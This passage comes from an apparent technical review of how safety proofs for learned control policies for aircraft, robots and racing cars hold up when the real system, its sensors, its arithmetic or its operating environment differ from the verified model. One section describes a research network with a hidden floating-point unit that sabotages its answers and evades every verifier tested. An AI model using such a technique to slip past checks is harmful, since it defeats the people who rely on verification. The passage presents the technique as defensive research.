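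Researchers call such guarantees *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Approximately" refers to the failure share *e*, and "probably" to the confidence. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee can be given without knowing the probability distribution behind the samples, but warns that the permitted share of failures may be undesirable in safety-critical applications. A proof over a range of parameters permits no exceptions within the range, whereas a PAC guarantee for 99% of forests allows the policy to crash every time in the remaining 1%.

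### Sampling guarantees for uncertain models

Cubuktepe and colleagues applied this reasoning to a drone that delivers a payload in a valley with changing weather. Their model has 266,880 states and 2,500 uncertain parameters, which describe how the wind changes and how it pushes the drone. Once every parameter has a value, the model is an ordinary MDP, and a model checker can determine whether some policy reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9.

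The team drew 1,000 sets of values under each of three assumptions about the wind. They concluded with 99.9999% confidence that a good enough policy exists for at least 86%, 78% and 75% of all sets, respectively. Their formula comes from *scenario optimisation*, a technique that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. As with the zero-failure formula, the required number of samples does not depend on the number of states or parameters.

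This result allows a different policy for each set of weather parameters, but a drone that carries one fixed network needs a stronger guarantee. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) computes a single policy that has to work for all the sampled parameter values. The method requires complete knowledge of each sampled environment, a requirement that Schnitzer and colleagues removed.

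Most of the experiments used 600 sampled environments, 300 to train a policy and 300 to verify it. The separation matters because a policy adjusted to the verification environments might do well only in those. The transition probabilities in each environment are unknown, so the method estimates them from up to a million simulated runs per environment. The estimates for each environment are used to build an interval MDP, which gives a lower bound on the policy's probability of success there.

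For a drone in wind, the lowest of the 300 limits was 0.71. The zero-failure argument works for this number even though nobody chose it in advance. If the policy falls below some level of performance in a share *e* of all environments, the lowest of *N* samples can be above that level only if all *N* are, which has probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. With 300 samples and 99% confidence, this would limit the share of environments with a success probability below 0.71 to 1.5%. The reported limit is 2.7% because the calculation also allows for some of the 300 estimates being wrong. The policy did worse than 0.71 in only 0.3% of 1,000 new environments.

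A valid guarantee can still describe a mediocre policy. The drone's chance of success in a new environment is at least 0.973 × 0.71, or about 0.69, so it might fail on almost a third of its flights. In a small aircraft-collision benchmark with 303 states, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target without a collision was only 0.59, again for all but 2.7% of environments.

Two newer papers extend this work. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues must divide its permitted error among all the transitions it estimates, so its guarantees weaken as the model grows. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by working directly from the results of complete runs. It can handle continuous states, and its guarantees stayed close to the observed safety in a larger grid world where the older guarantees became much weaker, but it needs an additional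 assumption about how performance is measured. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) constructs a type of barrier function from a finite number of sampled disturbances and derives a safety guarantee with no time limit.

### The new case must come from the same source

All of these guarantees assume that the new environment comes from the same source as the samples. Suppose a drone fails on every gusty day and no others, and 0.5% of days in a valley are gusty. If engineers test it there on 459 randomly chosen days, they have a 10% chance of seeing no failures. If they see none, they will be right to claim that it fails there on fewer than 1% of days. But if the operator moves the same drone and policy to a mountain ridge where 20% of days are gusty, it will fail on one day in five, even though the claim was correct for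 the valley.

The samples also have to be independent. Flying 459 times on one calm afternoon tests the policy in only one kind of weather. The formula doesn't reveal either mistake, so engineers have to justify the choice of source separately, and someone has to check during operation that it still applies.

If a model of the new environment is available before the system starts, one can instead check the policy in that environment, without depending on the source. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) does this with short lists of rules written by large language models. In one task, a robot has to visit three goals in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. The language model is given only a few small grids. Before each run on a new grid, a program builds the MDP for that grid and uses PRISM to check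 whether a stored list of rules meets all the requirements. If none does, the program requests a new list or postpones the run.

On random test grids, some much larger than the training grids, the rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 met the requirements in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Checking a stored list of rules took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds for writing a new one. The check makes reuse safe, because without it the robot would use inadequate rules on about 9% of new grids.

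In another case from the same experiments, the new environments differed more from the training examples. The language models wrote rules for Pac-Man games of length 14 to 18, where the probability of the ghosts catching Pac-Man had to be at most 0.56. Some of the rules passed at length 20, but no controller of any kind passed at greater lengths. The test was hard, since at length 50 the limit was only 0.009 above the lowest achievable probability. Even so, no number of successful short games would have supported a claim about long ones. Arya and colleagues also note that their guarantees hold only if the model of each new environment is exact.

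### A situation outside the model

A safety theorem guarantees that the probability of an NMAC is at most a certain number, provided the aircraft behave as the model describes. If a second intruder appears, a model with one intruder no longer describes the encounter. The theorem is still true, but it implies nothing about the safety of that flight.

For example, the policy may order a climb to avoid the first intruder and send the aircraft towards the second. The proof could not have revealed this danger because the model has no variable for the second intruder's altitude, and its bad states do not include a collision with that intruder.

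Engineers can respond by enlarging the model. They can add a second intruder, although this greatly increases the number of states. They can also add a general disturbance, such as any vertical acceleration up to a certain limit. The proof then covers every cause whose effect stays within the limit, including causes nobody thought of. A strong gust and a damaged wing flap count as the same disturbance if they push the aircraft equally hard. This is the best answer to the objection that engineers cannot foresee everything, because they need to foresee only the size of the effects.

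A large enough disturbance, however, makes safety impossible to prove. For example, an intruder that can accelerate up or down at one eighth of *g* for 15 seconds can end up about 450 ft from where it would otherwise have been. An ownship that climbs at 1,500 ft per minute gains only 375 ft in the same time, so the worst-case intruder can follow it. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving each acceleration a probability, but then they have to know the probabilities. Some events also cannot be modelled as disturbances, such as the arrival of a second intruder, which adds another aircraft to avoid. Every enlarged model still leaves something out, and engineers cannot tell from the proof what is missing.

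### Disagreement between networks as a warning

Another approach is to look for signs that a policy is unreliable outside its training conditions. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) introduces a method based on the idea that good solutions to a problem resemble each other, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. Engineers train several networks on the same task with different random starting values, then compare how the networks behave in conditions absent from their training.

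A verifier makes this comparison for a whole range of inputs. For each pair of networks, it finds the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the range. It repeatedly checks whether any input makes the outputs differ by more than a given amount, each time halving the interval that contains the largest difference. Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others. The program removes the quarter of networks with the highest scores, recalculates, and repeats until the remaining scores are similar.

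Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) tested this on three control tasks in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*. They used 16 networks for each task, all of which had performed well in training.

| Task | What changed after training | Networks that failed | Networks kept | Failing networks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Much longer, shifted track | 11 of 16 | 3 | 0 |
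| Driving a car out of a valley | Goal further up, different start | 4 of 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Controlling internet traffic | Much heavier congestion | 9 of 16 | 3 | 0 |

The method removed every bad network, but it also discarded some good ones. Other ways of estimating the disagreement were less reliable than using a verifier. Gradient-based search left bad networks in both the pole and car tasks, and random sampling left them in some cases. Verification is slower, however, and the pole task alone needed 48,000 queries.

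The verifier covers every input in the range, so the comparison does not depend on how often each input occurs. This is an advantage over sampling guarantees, which hold only for the source the samples came from. But Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not guarantee good behaviour. They also assume that the problem has only one right solution, so two sound but different strategies would count as disagreement.

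Networks can also agree on the wrong answer. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis mostly about classification, shows that two networks that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can in principle disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 10%. Disagreement closely tracked the error rate in the thesis's experiments, but this was observed only for the networks and data tested.

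Shared mistakes are a particular concern for networks that imitate the same table. The early ACAS X table gives no alert late in an encounter when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. Ten networks that copied it faithfully would all make this mistake, and their agreement would look reassuring.

The method has a more basic limitation in unmodelled situations because engineers have to specify the range of inputs before they start. Disagreement between the networks is a useful warning about unfamiliar values of known inputs, but not about missing inputs. The longer track in the pole experiment was new to the networks, but its positions were still values of an input they already had. If the networks have inputs for only one intruder, they all receive the same description of it and no information about a second. They may therefore agree on an advisory that leads to a collision with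 the second.

### When the property leaves something out

A proof can cover an untested situation and still not rule out an accident, if the proven property does not describe what people want in that situation. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must "eventually" visit the break room. This property sets no deadline, so a robot that first visits after ten years satisfies it.

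The grid robot of Arya and colleagues shows how such an omission can affect safety. Its route has three legs, one to each goal, and it has to satisfy this requirement for every leg *k*:

P≥0.7 [ G ( leg k ⇒ ¬collision ) ]

G means "always" and ⇒ means "implies". The robot must have at least a 70% chance of avoiding the moving obstacle during that leg. This requirement applies to each leg separately, so a policy can satisfy the formula even if fewer than 70% of complete runs are free of collisions. If the legs were independent and each only just met the limit, the chance of completing all three without a collision would be 0.7³, or about 34%. If collisions on different legs always happened in different runs, it would be 10%.

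The requirement also stops applying when the robot reaches the third goal. This is harmless if the run ends there, but a new building might have the third goal on the obstacle's path. If the robot waits there for its next job, the obstacle will hit it on the next round. The model can represent this building, the calculation is correct, and all the requirements hold, because none of them covers collisions after the last goal.

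Extending the requirement to the whole run would correct both omissions:

P≥0.7 [ G ¬collision ]

This version may be too strict. G has no time limit, and the robot sometimes slips sideways when it moves, so a small risk repeated forever could make an eventual collision almost certain. The engineers would have to add a deadline or give the robot a safe place to wait. Either choice depends on how people will use the robot in the new building, which a model checker cannot derive from the old requirement.

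## What happens when the deployed system differs from the verified model?

A safety proof applies to a deployed aircraft or robot only if the machine behaves as the model describes. It can differ from the model in its *dynamics* (how it moves in response to commands), its *perception* (what its sensors and the software behind them report) or its *implementation* (the arithmetic its computer performs when it runs the network).

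### A small error in the dynamics

In the example of two aircraft in conflict, a collision probability of 0.01 per step and a resolution probability of 0.90 gave a probability of 0.0110 of ever colliding. Suppose that the real aircraft climb a little more slowly than the model assumes, so each step ends in a collision with probability 0.02 and resolves the conflict with probability 0.89. Then

P = 0.02 + 0.09P

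which gives P = 0.02/0.91, or about 0.022. The risk has doubled, although the model checker made no mistake.

Flight tests can reveal a difference like this one, but an operator might not notice it for a long time. The chance of getting through 100 conflicts without a collision is 33% if the model is right and 11% if the true risk is twice as high, so such a record is only weak evidence that the model is right.

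A proof that held for every collision probability up to 0.02 per step would have covered the slower aircraft, but the engineers would have needed to know how wrong their model could be before they could choose that limit.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) compared proofs with real driving. A small racing car had to follow a hallway and take a right-angled turn. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of its laser rays. A neural network converted these distances into a steering command ten times a second. The throttle stayed constant, and the car reached about 2.4 metres per second.

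The model combined equations for the car's position, speed and heading with a geometric formula for the length of each ray. The team left out the car's sideways slip because most verification tools could not handle it, and saw no significant loss of accuracy at these speeds.

Twelve networks were trained by reinforcement learning, six with DDPG and six with TD3, a later method designed for more stable training. They used only 21 of the LiDAR's 1,081 rays, because every extra ray made verification much harder.

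The verification tool, Verisig, checked whether a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds. It divided the strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide and used narrower pieces if the proof failed. It proved the property for two DDPG networks and five TD3 networks. It had not finished with the other four DDPG networks after ten hours on the narrowest pieces, and the software crashed on the remaining TD3 network.

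The team then drove the car in a hallway with the same dimensions. They tested each network ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is more lenient than the 30 cm clearance required in the proof.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
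| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

The extra crashes came from reflections. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the LiDAR gets no echo from the wall and registers open space in that direction. The formula for the rays could not represent this, so the proof did not cover it. Covering the surfaces did not remove every fault, and some of the remaining ones also caused crashes.

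The proofs did not show which networks would cope with reflections. In the uncovered hallway, one verified DDPG network was safe in 0 of 10 runs and the other in 2 of 10, while each of the five verified TD3 networks was safe in 9 of 10. With only ten runs per network, a result of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to almost 100%, but the difference between 0 and 9 is too large to be chance.

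With the hallway's surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and those without a proof in 45 of 50 (90%). The model evidently described the covered hallway well, but these nearly equal rates don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving there. Two of the DDPG networks that Verisig never finished verifying were safe in 8 of 10 runs even with the surfaces uncovered.

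The study also covers only six networks per method on a single task, so it doesn't show that TD3 generally produces more robust policies. Simulations provide some evidence that it does. When the team removed five rays at random near the turn, two DDPG networks were safe in 24% and 51% of runs, and two TD3 networks in 75% and 83%. So engineers could model the fault once they had seen it, but they could not train a network that coped with it reliably.

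### Adding the sensor's faults to the model

Four years later, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, built the reflections into the model. They kept the geometrical formula for a perfect scan and trained a second network to predict which rays the hallway would reflect, given the car's position and heading. The model sets those rays to the LiDAR's maximum range and leaves the others unchanged. A network that predicted the faulty distances directly would have worked less well, because its output changes smoothly and would include many values that never occur, between the true distance and the maximum.

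The training data were 115 recorded runs from the racing-car study. The largest noise model predicted every ray correctly in nearly all the scans, but a large network makes the proof harder, so the team used a smaller one for verification that predicted every ray correctly in 87% of scans. They also gave the car a *denoiser*, a network that cleans a faulty scan before the steering network receives it.

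With these additions, Verisig proved that the car gets safely around the turn from anywhere in a 20 cm strip. The steering network was one of the verified TD3 networks. The proof required 8,236 pieces, which averaged about three hours each.

To check the noise model, the team simulated four of the original steering networks without the denoiser and compared the share of safe runs with the real results:

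| Steering network | Real runs | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer | 80% | 88% |
| TD3, 64 units per layer | 90% | 92% |
| TD3, 128 units per layer | 90% | 98% |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer | 0% | 29% |

The simulation ranks the networks well but overestimates the worst one's success rate. If that rate were really 29%, the network would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. The comparison is also not an independent test, because the team had too few runs to set any aside and trained on all of them.

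The new proof therefore covers reflections in only one hallway, and only where the noise model predicts them. A new glass door would cause reflections elsewhere. Waite and colleagues left driving the car with the denoiser to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the new proof predicts real driving better than the first.

### Replacing a camera with its error rates

Geometry can predict a LiDAR scan in an empty hallway, but no simple formula gives the image a camera will record on a particular taxiway in a particular light. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves the images out of its model. It analyses an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way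 it is pointing. A simple controller then decides whether to steer left, right or straight on.

The team sorted the possible positions into five classes and the headings into three. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers and counted its mistakes. These were the results for heading:

| True heading | Classified as left | Classified as straight | Classified as right |
|---|---|---|---|
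| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

In the model, these percentages replace both the camera and the network. If the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, the controller receives "left" with probability 0.304, "straight" with probability 0.675 and "right" with probability 0.021. These probabilities, the controller's rules and a simple description of how the aircraft moves form a small Markov chain for PRISM to analyse. Its size does not depend on the number of layers in the network or pixels in the image.

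The chain shows how errors combine. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The controller steers right with probability 0.27, mainly because TaxiNet mistakes "straight" for "left". The aircraft is now right of the centreline and pointing right. From there, the controller steers further right with probability 0.037, which takes the aircraft past the 35° heading limit. This two-decision sequence alone has a probability of about 1%. The corresponding probability on the left is practically zero, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading much more reliably.

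The percentages are estimates, which matters most for rare errors. TaxiNet did not classify any of the 2,101 images with a left heading as "right", so the model assigns that error zero probability. With 95% confidence, the data rule out only error rates above about 0.14%. The team also computed confidence intervals for the final result, but ignored errors that never occurred in the data. That calculation could cover no more than four time steps within two hours, while the version with single estimates covered 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

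Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that these conditions stay the same. A follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), shows how much these assumptions matter. It divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

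They then computed the risk of straying too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps each. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

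The pooled model draws every image from the same mixture, as if the light could change at random from one step to the next. Its result of 0.307 is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for darkness. All five calculations are correct for their own error rates, so an engineer could not detect the problem with night operations from the pooled calculation alone.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for periods whose order is unknown in advance. If the risk in every type of period is at most ε, then the risk over *k* periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. For ε = 0.03 and ten periods, the limit is 26%. The rule requires a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that holds at the start and still holds after a period of any type. It also covers only the types of period included in the analysis, so an analysis based on images of bright and dark taxiways does not cover fog.

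### Testing whether the model still fits

An operator who moves a verified system to a new airport could collect images there and check whether the old error rates still apply. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine this check with the proof. They call the proof about the model *verification* and the comparison of the model with new data *validation*.

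The model is an interval MDP, which gives each error rate a range. Suppose the camera software was right on 90 of 100 training images in one cell of the state space. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy there runs from about 82% to 95%. A model checker then computes the lowest probability of success for any accuracies within such ranges.

To validate the model, the team collects data in the new environment and calculates the probability that the true rates there lie inside the old ranges. In the example, assuming every accuracy was equally likely beforehand, this probability is about 92% if the software is right in 88 of 100 new images, and well under 1% if it is right in only 70. The team can then state how confident it is that the model fits the new environment and, if it does, the minimum probability that the system succeeds.

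Using wider ranges in the verified model makes the guarantee more likely to apply to a new environment but also weakens it, so engineers have to choose how strong a guarantee to give up for broader coverage.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The team collected four new datasets in the original environment and ten in environments where the estimates had a constant error. The confidence that the model fitted was 0.65 to 0.78 in the original environment and 0 in all ten altered ones. The agent reached the target in every run in the original environment, but in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs in the altered ones.

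This separation would be less clean in practice. The team left out environments with smaller errors because they could not tell whether these still matched the model, and these are the cases where an operator would need the most help. The confidence values are medians over all the cells, so the model may fit much worse in up to half of them. The theorem behind the nested statement applies to a more cautious version that uses the worst cell instead of the median.

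The method also assumes that the engineers know the dynamics and the controller exactly. If an aircraft became heavier, new images would not show it. A confidence of 0 means only that the old guarantee no longer supports using the system in the new environment, where it may still be safe.

### When the computer's arithmetic differs

Most network verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In single precision (32 bits), 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision (64 bits), it gives 1. The order of operations can also change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

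Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to break verified claims about image classifiers. They darkened an image until a verifier could only just prove that small changes would not affect the network's answer. Then they searched for a small change that did affect it when the network ran on a real computer. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

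The search deliberately created near-ties, so 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of how often rounding matters for ordinary inputs. Collision-avoidance networks also have near-ties close to decision boundaries, where rounding could swap the best and second-best advisories. In an honestly trained network this would probably have little effect on safety, since nearly equal scores mean the advisories are about equally good. But a proof that leaves no margin for rounding does not cover such a swap.

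The effect can be much larger if someone designs a network to exploit it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a hidden unit that computes a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and changes the network's answers depending on the result. One of their image classifiers was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% of the time in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all ten missed this kind of sabotage. One of the verifiers was β-CROWN, a forerunner of the tool that won the 2026 competition.

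Other versions responded to the order of addition, which can depend on details that few engineers would think to record. One network worked normally on a graphics processor when it classified ten images at a time but failed when it classified them one by one. All the verifiers detected that network but missed a subtler version. No computer in the experiment triggered the subtler version, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it because another computer might trigger it. These results are most relevant to a buyer who relies on a verifier to decide whether a supplier's network is safe. They do not show that ordinary training produces such networks.

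*Quantisation* is a more obvious change, in which engineers replace a network's weights with a small set of coarser values to save memory and time. Suppose a policy gives "climb" the score 0.34x and "descend" the score 0.26x + 0.06, and takes the action with the higher score. It climbs whenever x is above 0.75. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.3x and 0.3x + 0.1, so the quantised policy always descends. A proof that the original policy climbs for every x between 1 and 2 is still correct, but the quantised policy on the aircraft descends throughout that range.

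*Compilation*, which translates a network into instructions for a particular chip, can also change the arithmetic by reordering sums or replacing an operation with a faster equivalent. Jia and Rinard warn that such optimisations, or lower-precision hardware, can invalidate even proofs that allow for rounding, if the verifier assumed a different calculation.

One remedy is to analyse the calculation that the computer will actually perform. Szász and colleagues show that simple interval bounds hold for the deployed network if the computer always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses that order and the same precision and rounding. Keeping the order fixed is difficult on graphics processors, which split sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. It should be easier for networks as small as those for VerticalCAS, which could run on a single processor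 core.

Quantisation can also help. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Jia and Rinard suggest designing networks this way so that different computers produce identical results. Engineers then have to verify the quantised network instead of the original.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

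*Conformance testing* compares a model with the real system by starting both in the same state, running them under the same conditions and measuring how far they diverge. Suppose a real drone's position never differs from the model's by more than 20 cm during a manoeuvre. If a proof shows that the modelled drone stays at least 50 cm from every wall, the real drone stays at least 30 cm away. However, it is difficult to establish from a limited number of tests that the difference will never exceed 20 cm.

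Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, give a probabilistic guarantee instead of an absolute one. They modelled both a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one as a point that moves forward and turns. To measure the model's error, they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its next state with the prediction. For the wheeled robot, they took the largest difference in 600 trials as the bound on this error.

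The formula for samples without a failure gives 95% confidence that the bound holds in at least 99.5% of trials. For the four-legged robot, which had only 100 trials, the figure is at least 97%.

The team then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the simulation and looked for controllers that still avoided obstacles and reached their goals. They accepted a controller if it succeeded in all 300 random simulated runs, which supports a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. They tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, which raised the odds that an inadequate one would pass by luck, but 20,000 further simulated runs confirmed the result for the final two. The method only requires running a controller and observing the outcome, so it would also work for a learned policy.

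All 40 follow-up runs on the real wheeled robot and all 10 on the real four-legged robot succeeded without further tuning. This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the figure from simulation. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 7% for the wheeled robot and about 26% for the four-legged one.

The measured bound also applies to one step at a time, while a run can last 200 steps. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, a 200-step run has only a 37% chance of staying within it throughout. Without assuming independence, the chance of exceeding the bound at least once could be as high as 200 × 0.5% = 100%, so the data provide no guarantee for a whole run. Guaranteeing that 99% of runs stay within the bound at every step would take about 60,000 trials instead of 600.

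The direction of the errors also matters. In the simulation, each disturbance is random, so many cancel out. Random errors of up to 1 mm to either side typically add up to about 6 mm over 100 steps. A wheel that always pulls 1 mm to the left moves the robot 100 mm off course over the same 100 steps, although no single step exceeds the bound. A reachable-set proof that allows the worst disturbance at every step would cover the faulty wheel, but its sets would grow much faster.

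Like other sampling guarantees, this one assumes independent samples and holds only for the distribution they came from. Akella and colleagues chose positions and commands at random. A controller near an obstacle, however, may keep choosing sharp turns, for which the model could be less accurate than average. A worn motor, a heavier load or a wet floor also changes the distribution, so engineers then have to measure the gap again.

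## What can flight testing show that proof cannot, and the reverse?

Measuring how much a real aircraft differs from its model requires flying the aircraft. A flight test runs the policy with the real sensors, computer and control surfaces in real air, so it checks the model's assumptions as well as the policy, including assumptions that nobody wrote down. But it covers only the situations that arise during the flight, and test crews deliberately avoid the most dangerous ones.

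### Replacing the simulation piece by piece

Engineers usually work up to a flight by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. If the behaviour changes at some stage, the part they have just replaced is the first suspect. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, describe the stages for a controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small jet that Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate for research:

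1. *Model in the loop*: the controller and a simulated aircraft run together in design software.
2. *Software in the loop*: the code that will fly replaces the design version of the controller.
3. *Hardware in the loop*: the code runs in the aircraft's own software framework, connected to a simulated aircraft that runs in real time.
4. *Ground test*: the real aircraft, parked, replaces the simulated one. Engineers send dummy commands and check that the sensors and control surfaces respond correctly.
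5. *Flight*.

The team had to skip the hardware-in-the-loop simulation because they had no aircraft model that could connect to the flight software.

Designers can easily overlook the limits of the real computer. The Citation's flight computer ran at 1,000 steps per second. Part of the learning calculation was too slow to finish within a one-millisecond step, so the team ran it only 20 times per second.

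For each flight, the crew works from *test cards*. A card typically gives the starting speed, altitude and configuration, the manoeuvre to fly, and the conditions under which the crew must stop. On the Citation, engineers could disengage the controller from one laptop and watch the controller's data live on another.

The engineers also introduced the controller's functions one at a time. In the first trials, they ran only the part that estimates how the aircraft responds to its controls, and checked those estimates after landing. They then added the part that improves the policy, and assessed the complete controller only after checking both parts.

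### A controller that learned in the air

The Citation controller had no training before take-off. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, explain that during each trial it learned a simple model of how the aircraft was responding and a policy for following commands to pitch or roll at a certain rate. Engineers had fixed everything else in advance, including the filters for the sensor signals and the settings that govern the learning. The computer generated the commands, and the pilots set the flaps and landing gear. So the controller learned to carry out manoeuvres but not to choose them, as a planner would have to.

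The controller forgot everything after each trial and started again. Over three campaigns, 7 of 36 trials did not meet the specification:

| Campaign | Trials | Failed | What happened in the failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Learned model inverted (2), oscillation (1), drift from level flight (1) |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Drift from level flight after too little learning time |
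| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Flaps extended to 40° and retracted during the trial |

In two trials, the controller's estimate of how the aircraft responds had the wrong sign, and in one of them the controller gave inverted commands. The ground test could confirm that a command moved the right control surface in the right direction, but it could not show what the controller would learn in the air.

The team had also used a genetic algorithm to search for the errors in the aircraft model that would most degrade the controller's performance, such as a centre of gravity 5 cm from its assumed position or an elevator 10% less effective. They then retuned the controller for the worst case. The search covered differences between the aircraft and its model, whereas an inverted estimate is a fault in the learning itself.

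The finished policy did not exist before take-off, so a verifier could not have checked it then. The verifier would instead have had to prove that a property of the learning rule holds for every response the aircraft might show. Flight testing needed no such proof, but Konatala and colleagues left four of their 15 listed design requirements untested, including those for behaviour in turbulence and after an engine failure.

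### Assumptions that failed in flight

A flight test can contradict a correct proof. In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested a hand-written safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights.

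One test limited the *load factor*, the force on the pilot in multiples of normal gravity (g), to between 0.2 and 4. Let N be the load factor, u the commanded load factor and τ a constant that describes how quickly the aircraft responds. The model was

dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

N always moves towards u and slows down as it gets closer, so it never passes u. If N starts between 0.2 and 4 and the filter keeps u in that range, N stays there too. This is a complete proof that no pilot input can take N out of that range in the model.

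In flight, the pilot pulled hard on the stick and the filter kept the command within its limits, but the measured load factor exceeded them by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. But the delay in their model cannot cause an overshoot, however long it is, so the real aircraft must have dynamics that the model leaves out. A proof could allow for these dynamics by capping the command at 3.5 g, for example, if engineers could show that the overshoot never exceeds 0.5 g.

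The overshoot was small, and the filter still kept the load far below what the pilot had requested. In another test, it kept the aircraft between an altitude floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft. These limits were artificial, so crossing them would not have endangered the aircraft. Flight testers often study hazards this way.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) also used an imaginary object, to find out which part of a system was failing. A small aircraft had to intercept a moving target that it tracked by camera. The learned policy had trouble keeping the target in view, and the team could not tell whether the policy or the camera system was at fault. When they replaced the target with a virtual one, whose position the computer supplied, the policy could intercept it. They flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight against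 a moving one.

The flights also revealed a slower position update rate than the policy had trained with. The aircraft received only 10 to 20 updates per second in earlier flights, compared with 40 to 50 in training. A closed-loop proof that assumed the faster rate would not have covered those flights.

The other difference appeared after the interception. In simulation, the run ended when the aircraft reached the target. In flight, the aircraft flew through the virtual target and continued, and in three of the six stationary engagements it made an aggressive manoeuvre to get the target back in view. The proofs for Gross's taxi policies similarly did not cover what happened after the second job. A flight test reveals such behaviour even if nobody anticipated it, because the aircraft keeps flying after the point where a simulated run would end.

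### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The best-known flights of learned policies also took place on the X-62A. In December 2022, the aircraft carried agents from the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four developers, each with its own software: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The agents practised dogfighting against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was on board.

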